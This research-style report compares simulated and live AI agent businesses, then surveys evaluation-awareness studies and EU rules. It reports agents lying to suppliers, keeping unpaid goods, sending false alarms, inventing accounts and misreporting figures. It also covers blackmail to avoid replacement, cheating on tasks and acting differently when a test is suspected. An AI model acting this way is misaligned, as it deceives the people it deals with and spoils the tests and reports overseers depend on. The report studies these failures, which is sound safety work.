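Developers need simulations to test situations that no recording covers. But it is hard to know beforehand how well a simulation predicts live behaviour, because agents have done few jobs in both simulation and reality. Selling snacks is one of them. In February 2025, Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, published Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business. By the end of March, Andon Labs and Anthropic had a Claude model running a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office.

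### How the simulated business works

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gives an agent $500 and a vending machine with 12 slots. The agent has to find suppliers, order stock, set prices and collect the takings. It has email, a search engine and several ways of keeping notes. It needs the notes because the model's context includes only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history. Another agent stands in for the person who fills the machine.

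Each tool call moves the simulated clock forward 5 minutes to 5 hours. The agent can also skip to the next morning, when it receives a list of sales and any new emails. The agent pays a daily fee of $2 to operate the machine. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or sooner if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row.

The agent looks up wholesalers online and emails them. If the address belongs to a real company, the software looks up what that company sells, and GPT-4o writes the company's reply the next day. Once the agent sends an order with quantities, a delivery address and an account number, the goods arrive within a few days.

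The simulation uses a formula in place of customers. GPT-4o chooses three numbers for each product: a reference price, the usual sales at that price, and the price elasticity, which sets how strongly sales respond to a change in price. Suppose a drink has a reference price of $2, sales of 10 a day and an elasticity of −1.5. A price of $2.20 is 10 per cent above the reference, so sales fall by 15 per cent to 8.5. The software then adjusts this figure for the day of the week, the month, the weather and the variety of products on offer. Finally, it adds random noise, rounds the result and limits it to the number in stock.

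These customers respond to prices, but they can't haggle, complain or ask for something the machine doesn't sell.

### Large differences between runs

An agent's score is its final net worth, which includes its cash, the cash still in the machine, and the unsold goods valued at the price it paid for them. Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times. For comparison, one person with no preparation did the job for five hours and finished with $844.

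Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average net worth, $2,218, but its worst run ended with $476 and no sales. OpenAI's o3-mini averaged $907 but increased its net worth in four of its five runs, while Sonnet did so in only three. If an increase counts as success, pass^2, the chance of succeeding twice in a row, is 0.6 for o3-mini and 0.3 for Sonnet. Someone who needed two machines to both make money might therefore have preferred o3-mini, although five runs are too few to be sure.

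The worst runs usually began with a small misunderstanding. A supplier's email gave a delivery date, and the agent assumed the goods had arrived by that morning. When it asked for them to be put in the machine, it got an error, because they would not arrive until later that day. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem, but in one run Sonnet announced that the business had closed, noticed that the $2 fee was still leaving its account, and reported this to the FBI as a cybercrime. Claude 3.5 Haiku threatened a supplier with legal action at one second's notice over goods that had already arrived. In its worst run, o3-mini began writing its tool calls as ordinary text and did nothing useful for about 1,300 messages.

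Backlund and Petersson checked whether the agents broke down because their memory was full, and found little evidence that they did. Sonnet stopped selling 51 days after its memory filled, on average, while Haiku stopped 24 days before its memory filled.

*AutoVend* (2026), a newer benchmark in which agents run vending machines, warns that a final result reveals little about why an agent succeeded or failed. For example, the trace of Sonnet's best run shows that the agent kept ordering goods while it had plenty in storage, and that it ended with less cash than it started with. Its score was high because the unsold goods counted at full cost.

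### The shop in Anthropic's office

The real shop was a small fridge with some baskets on top and an iPad for payment. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes its first month, and *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) describes what followed. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers on Slack, an office messaging service.

| | Phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|
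| Model | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.0, later 4.5 |
| Duration | About a month in spring 2025 | Several months, up to December 2025 |
| Location | San Francisco | San Francisco, New York and London |
| Tools | Web search, email, notes, Slack, price changes | Also a web browser, customer records, the cost of each item, payment links and reminders |
| Other agents | None | A "chief executive" and a designer of branded goods |
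| Human help | Andon Labs restocked the shop and acted as its wholesaler | People delivered goods, checked purchases and sorted out the agent's mistakes |
| Financial result | Lost money | Few loss-making weeks by the end |

In phase one, Claudius was good at finding suppliers and refused requests for dangerous items, but it was a poor shopkeeper. Its biggest loss came after an employee jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal. Others wanted cubes too, and Claudius quoted prices without checking the cost, so it sold many for less than it had paid. It also gave discount codes to people who asked for them and gave some goods away. When an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for the 25 per cent staff discount, Claudius agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

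Claudius also made mistakes unrelated to generosity. It told customers to send money to a payment account it had made up. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind.

Andon Labs was meanwhile installing similar machines elsewhere. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) lists seven machines, six language models, more than 500 users and over $14,000 in sales.

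### What helped in phase two

Anthropic considers making Claudius follow procedures one of the most effective changes. Before quoting a price or a delivery date, Claudius now had to research both. Its prices went up and its delivery times got longer, but both became more realistic.

The new chief executive, an agent called Seymour Cash, was less useful. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80 per cent and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Cash approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it refused. Anthropic attributes this to Cash and Claudius running on the same model, which gave them the same blind spots. As in the chemical-plant study, fixed rules would probably work better than a second model. For example, checkout software could refuse any price below cost.

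Cash's messages also show why an agent's own account should not be used as a financial record. In one message, Cash reported revenue of $2,649.20 against a target of $15,000 and gave the remaining gap as $12,287.25, when it was $12,350.80.

Claudius also remained easy to mislead. It was ready to agree on a January price for onions months ahead, until someone pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. After a report of shoplifting, it offered an employee a job as a security guard at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. During a vote on the chief executive's name, it believed an employee's unsupported claim about how colleagues had voted, then announced that another employee had become the actual chief executive.

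### Which failures the simulation had shown

Some of the shop's failures had already appeared in the simulation. Others could not have appeared there:

| Failure in the real shop | In the 2025 simulation? |
|---|---|
| A false belief followed by alarmed emails | Yes, with several models |
| Prices that were too low | Yes, GPT-4o mini outsold the human but charged too little |
| Discounts and gifts for people who asked | No, customers couldn't talk |
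| Directing payments to an invented account | No, customers didn't need payment instructions |
| Charging $3 for a drink available free nearby | No, the demand formula had no competing seller |
| Believing a false claim about a vote | No, the agent had no colleagues to mislead it |

The clearest warning came from Claudius's false beliefs. On 31 March 2025, it described a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee named "Sarah". When a real employee corrected it, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. The next morning, it promised to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes, and Claudius tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. The simulated agents had behaved in much the same way when they sent messages to the FBI and to suppliers.

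The simulation was less accurate about how the episode would end. Claudius realised that it was 1 April, wrote in its notes that somebody had modified it as an April Fool's joke, and went back to work, whereas Sonnet's simulated business never recovered. The people in the office may explain the difference, since the simulated agent received only an automatic instruction to continue. But nobody knows exactly what started or ended the real episode.

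Discounts were among Claudius's most persistent problems, but the simulation did not reveal this. Running it more often would not have helped, because repetition can reveal a rare failure only if the environment can produce the situation that triggers it, and the 2025 demand formula could not produce a request for a discount.

A simulator contains only the difficulties its designers put into it, though an agent can respond to them in unexpected ways. In Vending-Bench, the scripted delivery delays and continuing daily fee led an agent to write a report to the FBI, which nobody had scripted. The difficulties that Anthropic's staff invented in the real shop, from tungsten cubes to onion contracts, had no counterpart in the simulation.

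A developer could look for such gaps before going live by listing everyone who will be able to message the agent and checking that the simulation includes them. For the office shop, the list would have begun with the customers. In a control room, it would include operators, visiting scientists and anyone who can write in the logbook.

### Why this is not a controlled comparison

The simulation differed from the real shop in many ways. The 2025 paper did not test Claude Sonnet 3.7, the model that ran the shop in phase one. The shop's agent also had a different prompt and could ask people at Andon Labs for advice for free. A model that gave away discounts on Slack might have done the same in the simulation if it had been able to message people there.

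Many of the customers were Anthropic employees who immediately tried to make Claudius misbehave, so ordinary customers would probably ask for free goods less often. There was also only one shop, and its month of trading can't be repeated, whereas Backlund and Petersson could see how much Sonnet's results varied over five simulated runs.

The real shop was partly simulated. In phase one, Claudius's email tool could not send real emails, and Andon Labs answered as the wholesaler without telling Claudius. The customers and the money were real, but the suppliers were closer to those in the simulation.

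The two phases of the shop are also hard to compare because the model, prompts and tools changed along the way, and the customers grew tired of pressing for discounts. Some of the improvement may have come from less demanding customers. Anthropic later let Wall Street Journal reporters try to trick the agent, partly because its own staff had lost interest.

A fairer test would give one model the same prompt and tools in simulation and in reality, then compare many simulated runs with runs on several real machines, which Andon Labs already has. Even if the profits differed, researchers could use the traces to check whether the same kinds of mistakes appeared in both.

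### Putting live failures back into the simulator

Developers can add difficulties seen in a live shop to the simulator. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* did this with lessons from the real machines. Its suppliers may overcharge or offer one deal and deliver another. Deliveries can be late, trusted suppliers can go out of business, and unhappy customers can demand refunds. A run now lasts a simulated year, typically 3,000 to 6,000 messages. The score is the final bank balance, so an agent can no longer raise it by stockpiling goods.

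Most of these additions concern suppliers, though. Andon Labs' list of changes does not include customers who bargain for discounts, and the problem returned in another live business, a café in Stockholm run by Google's Gemini. In a 2026 conference talk, Andon Labs co-founder Petersson said that a customer asked for a 99 per cent discount and Gemini agreed (Petersson, 2026, *Vending-Bench*). GPT-5.5, which later took over the café, was much harder to manipulate, but it also turned down an influencer who offered to promote the café in exchange for something free.

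Scores in the new simulation have risen quickly. Epoch AI, which republishes the scores on its *Vending-Bench 2* page, explains that each is an average of five runs. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with $15,515. By mid-November, Gemini 4 Carbon had overtaken it with $16,484, more than 30 times the starting money, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) ("An AI runs a vending machine for a year; Claude guesses it is an exam and comes twelfth").

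Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth with $9,628. It ordered in small quantities, missed the wholesale discounts and bargained weakly. It also recognised the benchmark and recalled from the published paper that every product has an elasticity, a reference price and base sales. Publishing a simulator's rules lets other researchers check them, but it also gives future models information about customers that no real shopkeeper could have.

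The simulation now shows failures very different from those in Anthropic's shop. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes how Claude Opus 5.5 took the prices it had paid, cut them by about a fifth, and told a new supplier that these were its old distributor's prices. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for. Opus and Grok 4.7 refused to refund customers. Andon Labs counted a false price as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning showed it had made the number up. This rule is sensible because models often misremember prices.

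Claudius had been too generous, whereas these agents were too ruthless. This may be because the models are newer, or because the simulation's prompt tells them that only the final bank balance counts. They may also treat customers worse when they believe the customers are fake. Petersson quotes an earlier Fable model that considered withholding a refund because the customer was simulated and nobody would be hurt. It is hard to say which explanation matters most until the same models run real shops under the same instructions.

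### Poor results in real businesses

High simulated profits have not yet led to reliable real ones. Petersson reported that the Stockholm café lost 6,000, in an unstated currency, during Gemini's first few months. It seemed to do better after the switch to GPT-5.5, but the two periods are not comparable because Gemini managed the opening, when newspaper coverage brought unusual demand.

GPT-5.5 also made a mistake that could not have shown up in a simulation of an always-open vending machine. When asked to justify the café's opening hours, it concluded that they were ideal because there were no sales outside them, but the café had never been open at any other time.

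In Andon Labs' newest benchmark, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, agents invent businesses and try to sell to real customers instead of operating in a simulated market. In December 2026, the 15 businesses on its page had made 12 sales in total, and every one was losing money, with losses ranging from $18 to $503. New businesses usually spend money before they earn any, so it is too early to call these failures. They are also harder to run than a vending machine with a known location and a steady flow of customers.

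### Starting a simulation from a live shop's history

Running a real business reveals problems that nobody planned, but it can't show how often a failure would recur. Andon Labs therefore copies a live business at a chosen moment, including the agent's real messages, notes and sales, and simulates everything that happens afterwards. This is similar to continuing the recorded Q7 run on a simulated magnet.

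Petersson described a test based on an AI-run radio station, where Gemini had played a song closely associated with Nazi marches after a listener requested it. Andon Labs copied the station and repeated the request 25 times with each of four models. Grok 4.3 played the song more than 90 per cent of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash about half the time. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 always refused. In some runs, Gemini's reasoning mentioned the song's history and the need for care, but Gemini still played it.

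Testing the situation behind a single embarrassing incident 25 times gave a measurement, though an uncertain one. A model that played the song 11 per cent of the time would still have about a 5 per cent chance of refusing all 25 times.

The method also makes the start of a test much more realistic. Petersson reported that models were far less likely to suspect a simulation, especially in the first few turns after the copy. In a live demonstration with a copied shop, the agent insisted it was running a real store. The advantage fades as the run continues, because software generates every new customer and reply.

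A copied shop is therefore best for checking whether a new model or prompt fixes a failure that has already happened. Andon Labs could copy the café at the moment of the 99 per cent request and try several models, discounts and wordings. It still needs real customers to find the next unexpected request, preferably with a limit on how much the agent can give away.

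## Models that can tell a test from real use

A simulation that works as intended can still give misleading results, because the model may recognise it and act differently in it. Claude Fable 5.2 recognised Vending-Bench, and an earlier Fable model considered withholding a refund because the customer was simulated.

Osprey's mock control system is easy to recognise because it reports beam positions of exactly zero and returns readings for magnets that don't exist. A good digital twin removes those clues, but an agent can still recognise the test if the request is unusually tidy or offers a suspiciously convenient way to misbehave.

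If an agent leaves magnet Q8 alone on the twin but changes it on the live machine, it may have held back on the twin because the situation looked like a test of caution. An agent might also do the opposite, adjusting Q8 on the twin because no real beam is at risk but asking the operator for help on the live machine.

### Detecting a test, mentioning it and acting on it

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to distinguish a test from real use. A model can detect a test without mentioning it, and can mention it without changing its behaviour, so researchers measure detection, mentions and behaviour changes separately. To measure detection, they show a model a transcript and ask whether it came from a test. To find out how often a model mentions tests unprompted, they search its written reasoning. Changes in behaviour are the hardest to establish, because researchers have to compare tests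 with live use, or alter the information the model has about its situation and see whether it acts differently.

A model can recognise far more tests than it mentions in its reasoning. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, analysed about 10,000 runs in which OpenAI's GPT-5.2 took tests for scheming, the covert pursuit of aims its users don't share. When asked, GPT-5.2 classified 99.99 per cent of the transcripts as tests, but its reasoning during the runs had mentioned a test of this kind in only 26.8 per cent.

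A model can also behave differently in a test without mentioning the test in its reasoning. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained coding models to add type hints (labels for the kind of data a variable holds) more often in settings that looked like tests. They then regenerated parts of the reasoning until they could detect no mention of a test. The main model still used type hints 7.0 percentage points more often in test-like settings, and a smaller model used them 65.3 points more often. A developer therefore can't rule out this behavior by searching the reasoning for words like "test". Because the researchers trained the models to behave this way, the figures don't measure how common the problem is.

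### How well models recognise test transcripts

In 2025, Needham and colleagues carried out the first systematic study of whether models can tell a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) describes that study's data as 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use. Nine leading models classified the transcripts.

The study scored each model by its AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The best score was 0.83 across all transcripts and 0.95 for those where an agent used tools. Tests of agents may be easier to recognize because a mock has to imitate files, tools and replies as well as a user's words.

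Li and colleagues built a newer version with 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They ask each model up to five questions about a transcript and use the share of "test" answers as the rating, so three out of five gives 0.6. Some questions ask directly whether the conversation is a test, while others are indirect, such as whether it seems to have developed naturally or been planned.

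Across 12 models, the scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. In each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model tested scored highest. The scores are not directly comparable with those from 2025, because the transcripts and questions changed.

Needham and colleagues selected five questions that worked well for GPT-4.1 and used them for every model. Li and colleagues found that a fixed set can understate another model's AUROC by up to 0.08, so they chose the questions separately for each model.

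The agent's writing style also affects how natural a transcript seems. All the models rated real coding sessions with Claude as more natural than those with GPT or Gemini. If a facility compared Claude's live sessions with Gemini's test runs, some of the apparent difference between testing and production would come from the change of agent. It should compare live and test runs of the same agent.

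These studies probably overstate how often an agent notices a test during its work. The question prompts the model to look for signs of a test, and the model reads a finished transcript with no task of its own to do. Li and colleagues treat their result as an upper limit for this reason. However, the limit holds only if the model answers honestly, which nobody has checked.

### Claude and the blackmail scenario

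Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* (2025) contains the best-known comparison of a model's behaviour with its stated view of its situation. In the experiment, Claude Opus 4 managed email for a fictional company. It learned from the emails that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and was having an affair. The researchers wrote the scenario so that blackmail seemed the only way to prevent the replacement. Claude blackmailed the executive in 86 per cent of runs, and in 96 per cent when it also had a goal that conflicted with the company's plans.

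The researchers then added a notice to the instructions. It told Claude that it was either in an evaluation or in a real deployment, and that it should consider which before acting. They ran this version 500 times:

| Claude's stated conclusion | Share of runs | Approximate number | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The situation is real | 21.4% | 107 | 55.1% |
| This is an evaluation | 64.8% | 324 | 6.5% |
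| No conclusion | 13.8% | 69 | Not reported |

This comparison is correlational, so it does not establish that Claude behaved better because it believed it was in a test. The researchers did not control in which runs Claude would conclude that it was being tested. Every run had the same prompt, and the random choice of words led Claude's reasoning in different directions. Reasoning that began cautiously may have been more likely both to mention a test and to reject blackmail. In that case, caution would explain the difference, and the conclusion about the test might have had no effect.

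Claude's stated conclusion may also differ from what influenced its decision, since written reasoning can leave out important influences. Anthropic acknowledges that it therefore can't be sure of the explanation.

The researchers did control the notice, though, and it seems to have had a large effect. The figures imply about 80 cases of blackmail in the first two groups. Even if Claude had also blackmailed the executive in all 69 runs without a conclusion, the overall rate would have been only 30 per cent, far below the 86 or 96 per cent without the notice. Mentioning an evaluation may have made Claude suspicious, or the instruction to deliberate may have made it more careful, but the experiment can't separate these effects.

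Anthropic has since substantially reduced misbehaviour in the original blackmail tests. But a newer model's good score is harder to interpret, because the scenario is now famous and the model may recognise it.

### Telling the model that it is in a test

Later experiments changed the information given to the model and left everything else alone. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, used a programming task that offered an easy way to cheat. Some runs began with one extra sentence, which described the environment as part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour:

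| Model | Cheating without the sentence | Cheating with the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The drop for Fable 5.2 is much better evidence of cause and effect than the blackmail comparison, because the researcher chose which runs received the sentence. But that drop was measured on a single task in a few days' work, and peralice calls the findings tentative.

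According to the same post, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10 per cent of runs across a set of tasks designed to tempt models, compared with about 30 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, which made it seem much more honest. But when peralice gave it an ordinary benchmark task with an accidental flaw in the scoring, it exploited the flaw. A facility that tested Fable 5.2 only with deliberate traps could have misjudged how it would handle a badly written task in production.

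OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) got an apparently different result in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. They studied long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, restriction or obstacle and has to decide what to do. Telling the agent only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Correctly describing what the evaluation measured raised the success rate substantially, and an incorrect description lowered it.

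The two results are consistent if disclosing the purpose of the test is what changes a model's behaviour. The sentence that changed Fable 5.2's behaviour revealed that the benchmark measured behaviour, which is close to stating the objective. Saying only that this is a test does not tell the model whether to be careful, clever or fast.

### Why recognising a test can make behaviour worse

Google DeepMind's *Models may behave worse when eval aware* examined those guesses in Gemini's reasoning. The researchers used three sets of tests: the blackmail scenario, a number-guessing game in which the agent could look up the answer, and 40 office tasks that pressured the agent to act unethically. In one office task, a clinic needs complete patient records to pass an audit, but some data are missing. The agent can report the gap or invent the data.

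Gemini took fewer unethical actions when it described the situation in its reasoning as a trap or a safety test, and more when it described the situation as a puzzle or a role-play without real consequences. In some blackmail runs, it treated the affair and the deadline as the pieces of a puzzle whose solution was blackmail.

Hsu and Arnesen found that all six models they studied succeeded less often in safety tests than in comparable live situations. The gap was largest for the models that most often misstated the test's objective. This is another correlation, as Google DeepMind points out, but it suggests why a test can make an agent look worse than it is.

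An agent may therefore behave better in live operation than it did in a test. If it changes Q8 on the twin, it may have treated the job as a puzzle in which any route to the target is allowed. That would still be worrying, because a difficult tuning problem on the live machine can also look like a puzzle. The developer could check for this explanation by repeating the request on the twin in the plain wording that operators use.

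### Changing the model's internal signals

Researchers can also try to change how a model interprets its situation without telling it anything. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, and some patterns in them are stronger when the text looks like a test. In a method called steering, researchers add or subtract such a pattern while the model runs. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) applies steering to six models whose internal numbers are open to outside researchers.

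In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, describes an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed patterns related to fake or suspicious content inside Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model then mentioned tests much less often and misbehaved more. Hobbhahn considers this consistent with awareness of the test having improved the model's behaviour, but adds that questions about causality remain. A pattern for "suspicious content" may have other functions, such as helping the model notice a fraudulent request, and losing those functions could be enough to cause misbehaviour.

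Editing a model's written reasoning has produced weaker effects. *Verbalized vs Behavioral Eval-Awareness in Frontier and Frontier-Adjacent Reasoning Models* (Jonnalagadda, 2026) cites a 2026 study by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff that inserted or removed sentences about being tested partway through the reasoning of open models. The edits had only a limited effect on the models' behaviour. Deleting such a sentence may change little because the suspicion it reports also exists elsewhere in the activations. Or the models may not act on the suspicion at all.

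The size and direction of the effect thus depend on the model and the test, and they can change considerably between versions, as they did between Fable 5.1 and 5.2.

### Measurements in the 2026 system cards

Developers publish safety results for a new model in a system card. The card for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, reports evaluation awareness in 43 per cent of transcripts from Anthropic's automated behaviour tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) compares this with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5.

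To produce the 43 per cent figure, an AI investigator with tools for examining activations studies each transcript, and a second model gives a score from 1 to 10. This method doesn't rely on asking the model or searching its reasoning. A score of 6 or more means that the internal evidence links awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made, which is a stricter standard than awareness alone.

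However, cheema points out that the card gives little or no estimate of how awareness of being tested changed the model's choices. The tests would understate Mythos 5.2's misbehaviour in live use if awareness made it more cautious in those transcripts, but overstate it if awareness made the model treat the tests as games. Readers can't tell from the 43 per cent figure alone which way to correct the results.

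The summary *Evaluation Awareness* reports an earlier figure from Anthropic's main behaviour tests. In about 29 per cent of transcripts, Anthropic found internal signs that Claude Mythos Preview considered it might be in a test. Anthropic counted these transcripts whether or not the suspicion influenced a choice, so the 29 and 43 per cent figures measure different things and do not show a trend.

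Anthropic also reported in 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more often than earlier models. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of US models within a few months. Recognizing a test can also spoil it as a measure of ability, as happened when Claude Opus 4.6 identified a web-search benchmark while taking it, according to Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026).

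Training is one cause of the increase. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that, on one set of tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in 20 per cent of runs near the start of its later training and in 80 per cent by the end. Anthropic had used very similar scenarios in that training. A control room faces a smaller version of this problem if its developers keep adjusting the agent's instructions until it passes the same twenty exercises. The developers should keep some exercises back and use them only for the final check.

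### Tests made from live conversations

The most direct way to make a test realistic is to start with something that really happened. Williams and colleagues do this in four steps:

1. They take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations from users who allow this use, and remove identifying information.
2. They cut each conversation just after one of the user's messages.
3. The new model writes the next reply.
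4. Software checks the replies for known kinds of misbehaviour and searches for new ones.

After releasing the model, they can run the same checks on live conversations and compare the rates.

To find out whether such tests are recognisable, the researchers used GPT-5.2 both to generate the replies and, in separate calls, to classify the transcripts. They also searched its reasoning for metagaming, which OpenAI defines as reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the scenario, such as how a grader will score the answer:

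| Source of transcripts | Classified as a test when asked | Metagaming in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Live conversations | 5.38% | 0.12% |
| Simulated from live conversations | 5.12% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on scored tasks | 100% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench, a programming benchmark | 100% | 29.06% |
| AIME, a mathematics competition | 99.93% | 1.46% |

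GPT-5.2 recognised almost every traditional test but could hardly distinguish the simulated conversations from live ones. Its explanations suggest it relied on obvious features, such as exam-style questions or an instruction to save the answer in a file called `solution.py`.

A control room could build tests the same way from its operators' saved requests, but it has far fewer of these than the about 1.3 million conversations OpenAI's researchers analysed. A fault that occurs 35 times in 100,000 replies would appear less than once, on average, in replies to 2,000 saved requests, so a facility would still need tests written specifically for rare and dangerous mistakes.

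For realism, Google's *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity* (Krakovna, Lindner and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini on coding tasks in codebases that the company's own safety researchers use. In this realistic setting, the models schemed only when the prompt encouraged them to pursue goals or gave them a hidden one, and even then only sometimes. Evaluation awareness was low, and those prompts caused most of it. If the developer's request sounded contrived, an agent could likewise recognise a test even in a faithful copy of the control room.

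### Making the tools' replies realistic

A test built from a chat can stop after one reply, but an agent goes on to read files, run programs and contact other services, all of which have to respond. Giving an untested agent the live tools would defeat the purpose of the test, because the agent could do real damage.

Williams and colleagues instead had a second language model write the tools' replies. They tried this with about 120,000 coding-agent sessions by OpenAI employees, and gave the model that wrote the replies four kinds of help:

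- the original session, so that it could repeat the recorded reply to an identical request and reproduce failures such as a lost connection
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which it could run commands
- a database of replies that the tools had given in other sessions
- read-only access to network services

To measure realism, researchers showed a judge model two endings of the same session, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. The judge chose the simulated ending 11.6 per cent of the time when the tool-writing model had no special help, and 49.5 per cent when it had all four kinds. Random guessing would give 50 per cent. The test is demanding because the judge can compare the endings directly, but a stronger judge might notice differences that this one missed.

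Control rooms already have equivalents for most of this help. The agent's traces contain past tool replies, the archiver contains past readings, and a read-only connection can supply current ones. None of these sources can show how the beam would respond to a new magnet setting, so a digital twin should calculate the response. A language model would be a poor substitute because it could produce a beam position that looks right but violates the physics.

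### When live use looks like a test

Even a perfectly realistic test may make a model suspicious, because a model may suspect a test when it is doing real work. When asked, GPT-5.2 suspected a test in 5.38 per cent of the live ChatGPT conversations. Many of these conversations came from people who were trying out the model's abilities or wanted help with school assignments, which do resemble tests.

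The rate can be much higher for coding agents. In one of Li and colleagues' experiments, six models read real coding sessions and answered two questions about each, giving the "test" answer about half the time on average. This rate is not comparable with OpenAI's because the questions and transcripts differ, but it shows that a real job can look artificial. A rare fault or a training exercise on an accelerator might easily look artificial too.

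Such mistakes could be dangerous, because an agent that mistook a live magnet for a simulated one might take a risk it would otherwise avoid. The control room should tell the agent truthfully when it is connected to the live machine, and enforce the limits in software in case the agent still treats the machine as simulated.

Tests can remain just as informative when an agent mistakes live use for a test, as long as it behaves the same way in both. Ivanov, a researcher who builds tests for scheming, argues that it would be acceptable for models to expect tests everywhere, provided they could not tell tests from real use. For example, if an agent suspects a test in 30 per cent of both its rehearsals and its live jobs, and reacts the same way in each, its rehearsals will still predict its live behaviour.

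Comparing test and live rates is therefore the decisive measure. The comparison reflects every cause of a difference, including faults in the test itself and any suspicion of being tested that the model's output doesn't show.

In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), Williams and colleagues used simulated conversations to predict how often GPT-5.4 would show each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They made these forecasts before looking at the live data. The median error across this and earlier GPT-5 models was a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would be about 7 or 15 in 100,000.

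The forecast for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator and presents this to the user as a search, was much worse. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the live rate was 35.2. The researchers attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and live environments, including a different system for running the model, which they have since changed. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the live environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The simulated conversations had seemed as natural to GPT-5.2 as live ones, so a low suspicion rate did not guarantee an accurate forecast.

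Simulation is most useful when a model's behaviour changes, which is also when a facility most needs a warning. For types of misbehaviour whose live rate changed by at least half between models, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. But across all 20 categories, it did not significantly beat the assumption that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor.

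The two rates must come from comparable situations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that monitoring of internal use found certain problem behaviours, such as working around safety checks to finish a user's task, in fewer than 0.01 per cent of replies. Comparing this with the failure rate in a test full of temptations would show little about evaluation awareness, because most everyday jobs contain no temptation. Hsu and Arnesen avoid this by matching each test with live decisions that involve a similar choice.

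A control room can compare the agent's behavior on the digital twin and on the live machine without letting it do any damage, for example by counting how often it proposes a write that nobody requested. The approval system records each proposal before anything reaches the machine, so the count includes writes that the operator rejects. The twin should use the same approval system and the same kinds of request.

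If the agent makes no such proposals in 300 jobs on the twin but nine in 300 matching live jobs, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. If the underlying rates were equal, all nine would occur in the live jobs only about once in 500 such comparisons. The facility should then withdraw the agent's write access and compare the traces to find out what differed. A count of zero in both places is encouraging, but 300 clean jobs are still compatible with a true rate of about 1 per cent.

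## Logging and testing rules in EU law and industrial guidance

Control rooms that compare an agent's behaviour on a digital twin with its behaviour on the live machine currently do so voluntarily. The European Union's AI Act will require logging, testing and human oversight for some agents that run equipment, but most of these duties begin in December 2027 or later. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies published more detailed, voluntary guidance for industrial sites in December 2025.

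### Which control systems count as high-risk

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. Annex III of the original Act, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), lists sensitive uses, including AI that serves as a safety component in road traffic or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. An agent can also be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that already needs an outside safety assessment under the laws listed in Annex I, as many medical devices do.

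In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus, narrowed the meaning of "safety component". AI used only for purposes such as efficiency, convenience or better performance no longer counts as one, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

Suppose a water company has an agent that adjusts its pumps to use cheap electricity at night. If the agent slows a pump too much, low pressure can let contaminated water seep into the pipes or leave firefighters without a working hydrant. The agent is therefore probably high-risk, even if the company calls it a cost-saving tool. Recital 55 of the original Act gives water-pressure monitoring as an example of a safety component.

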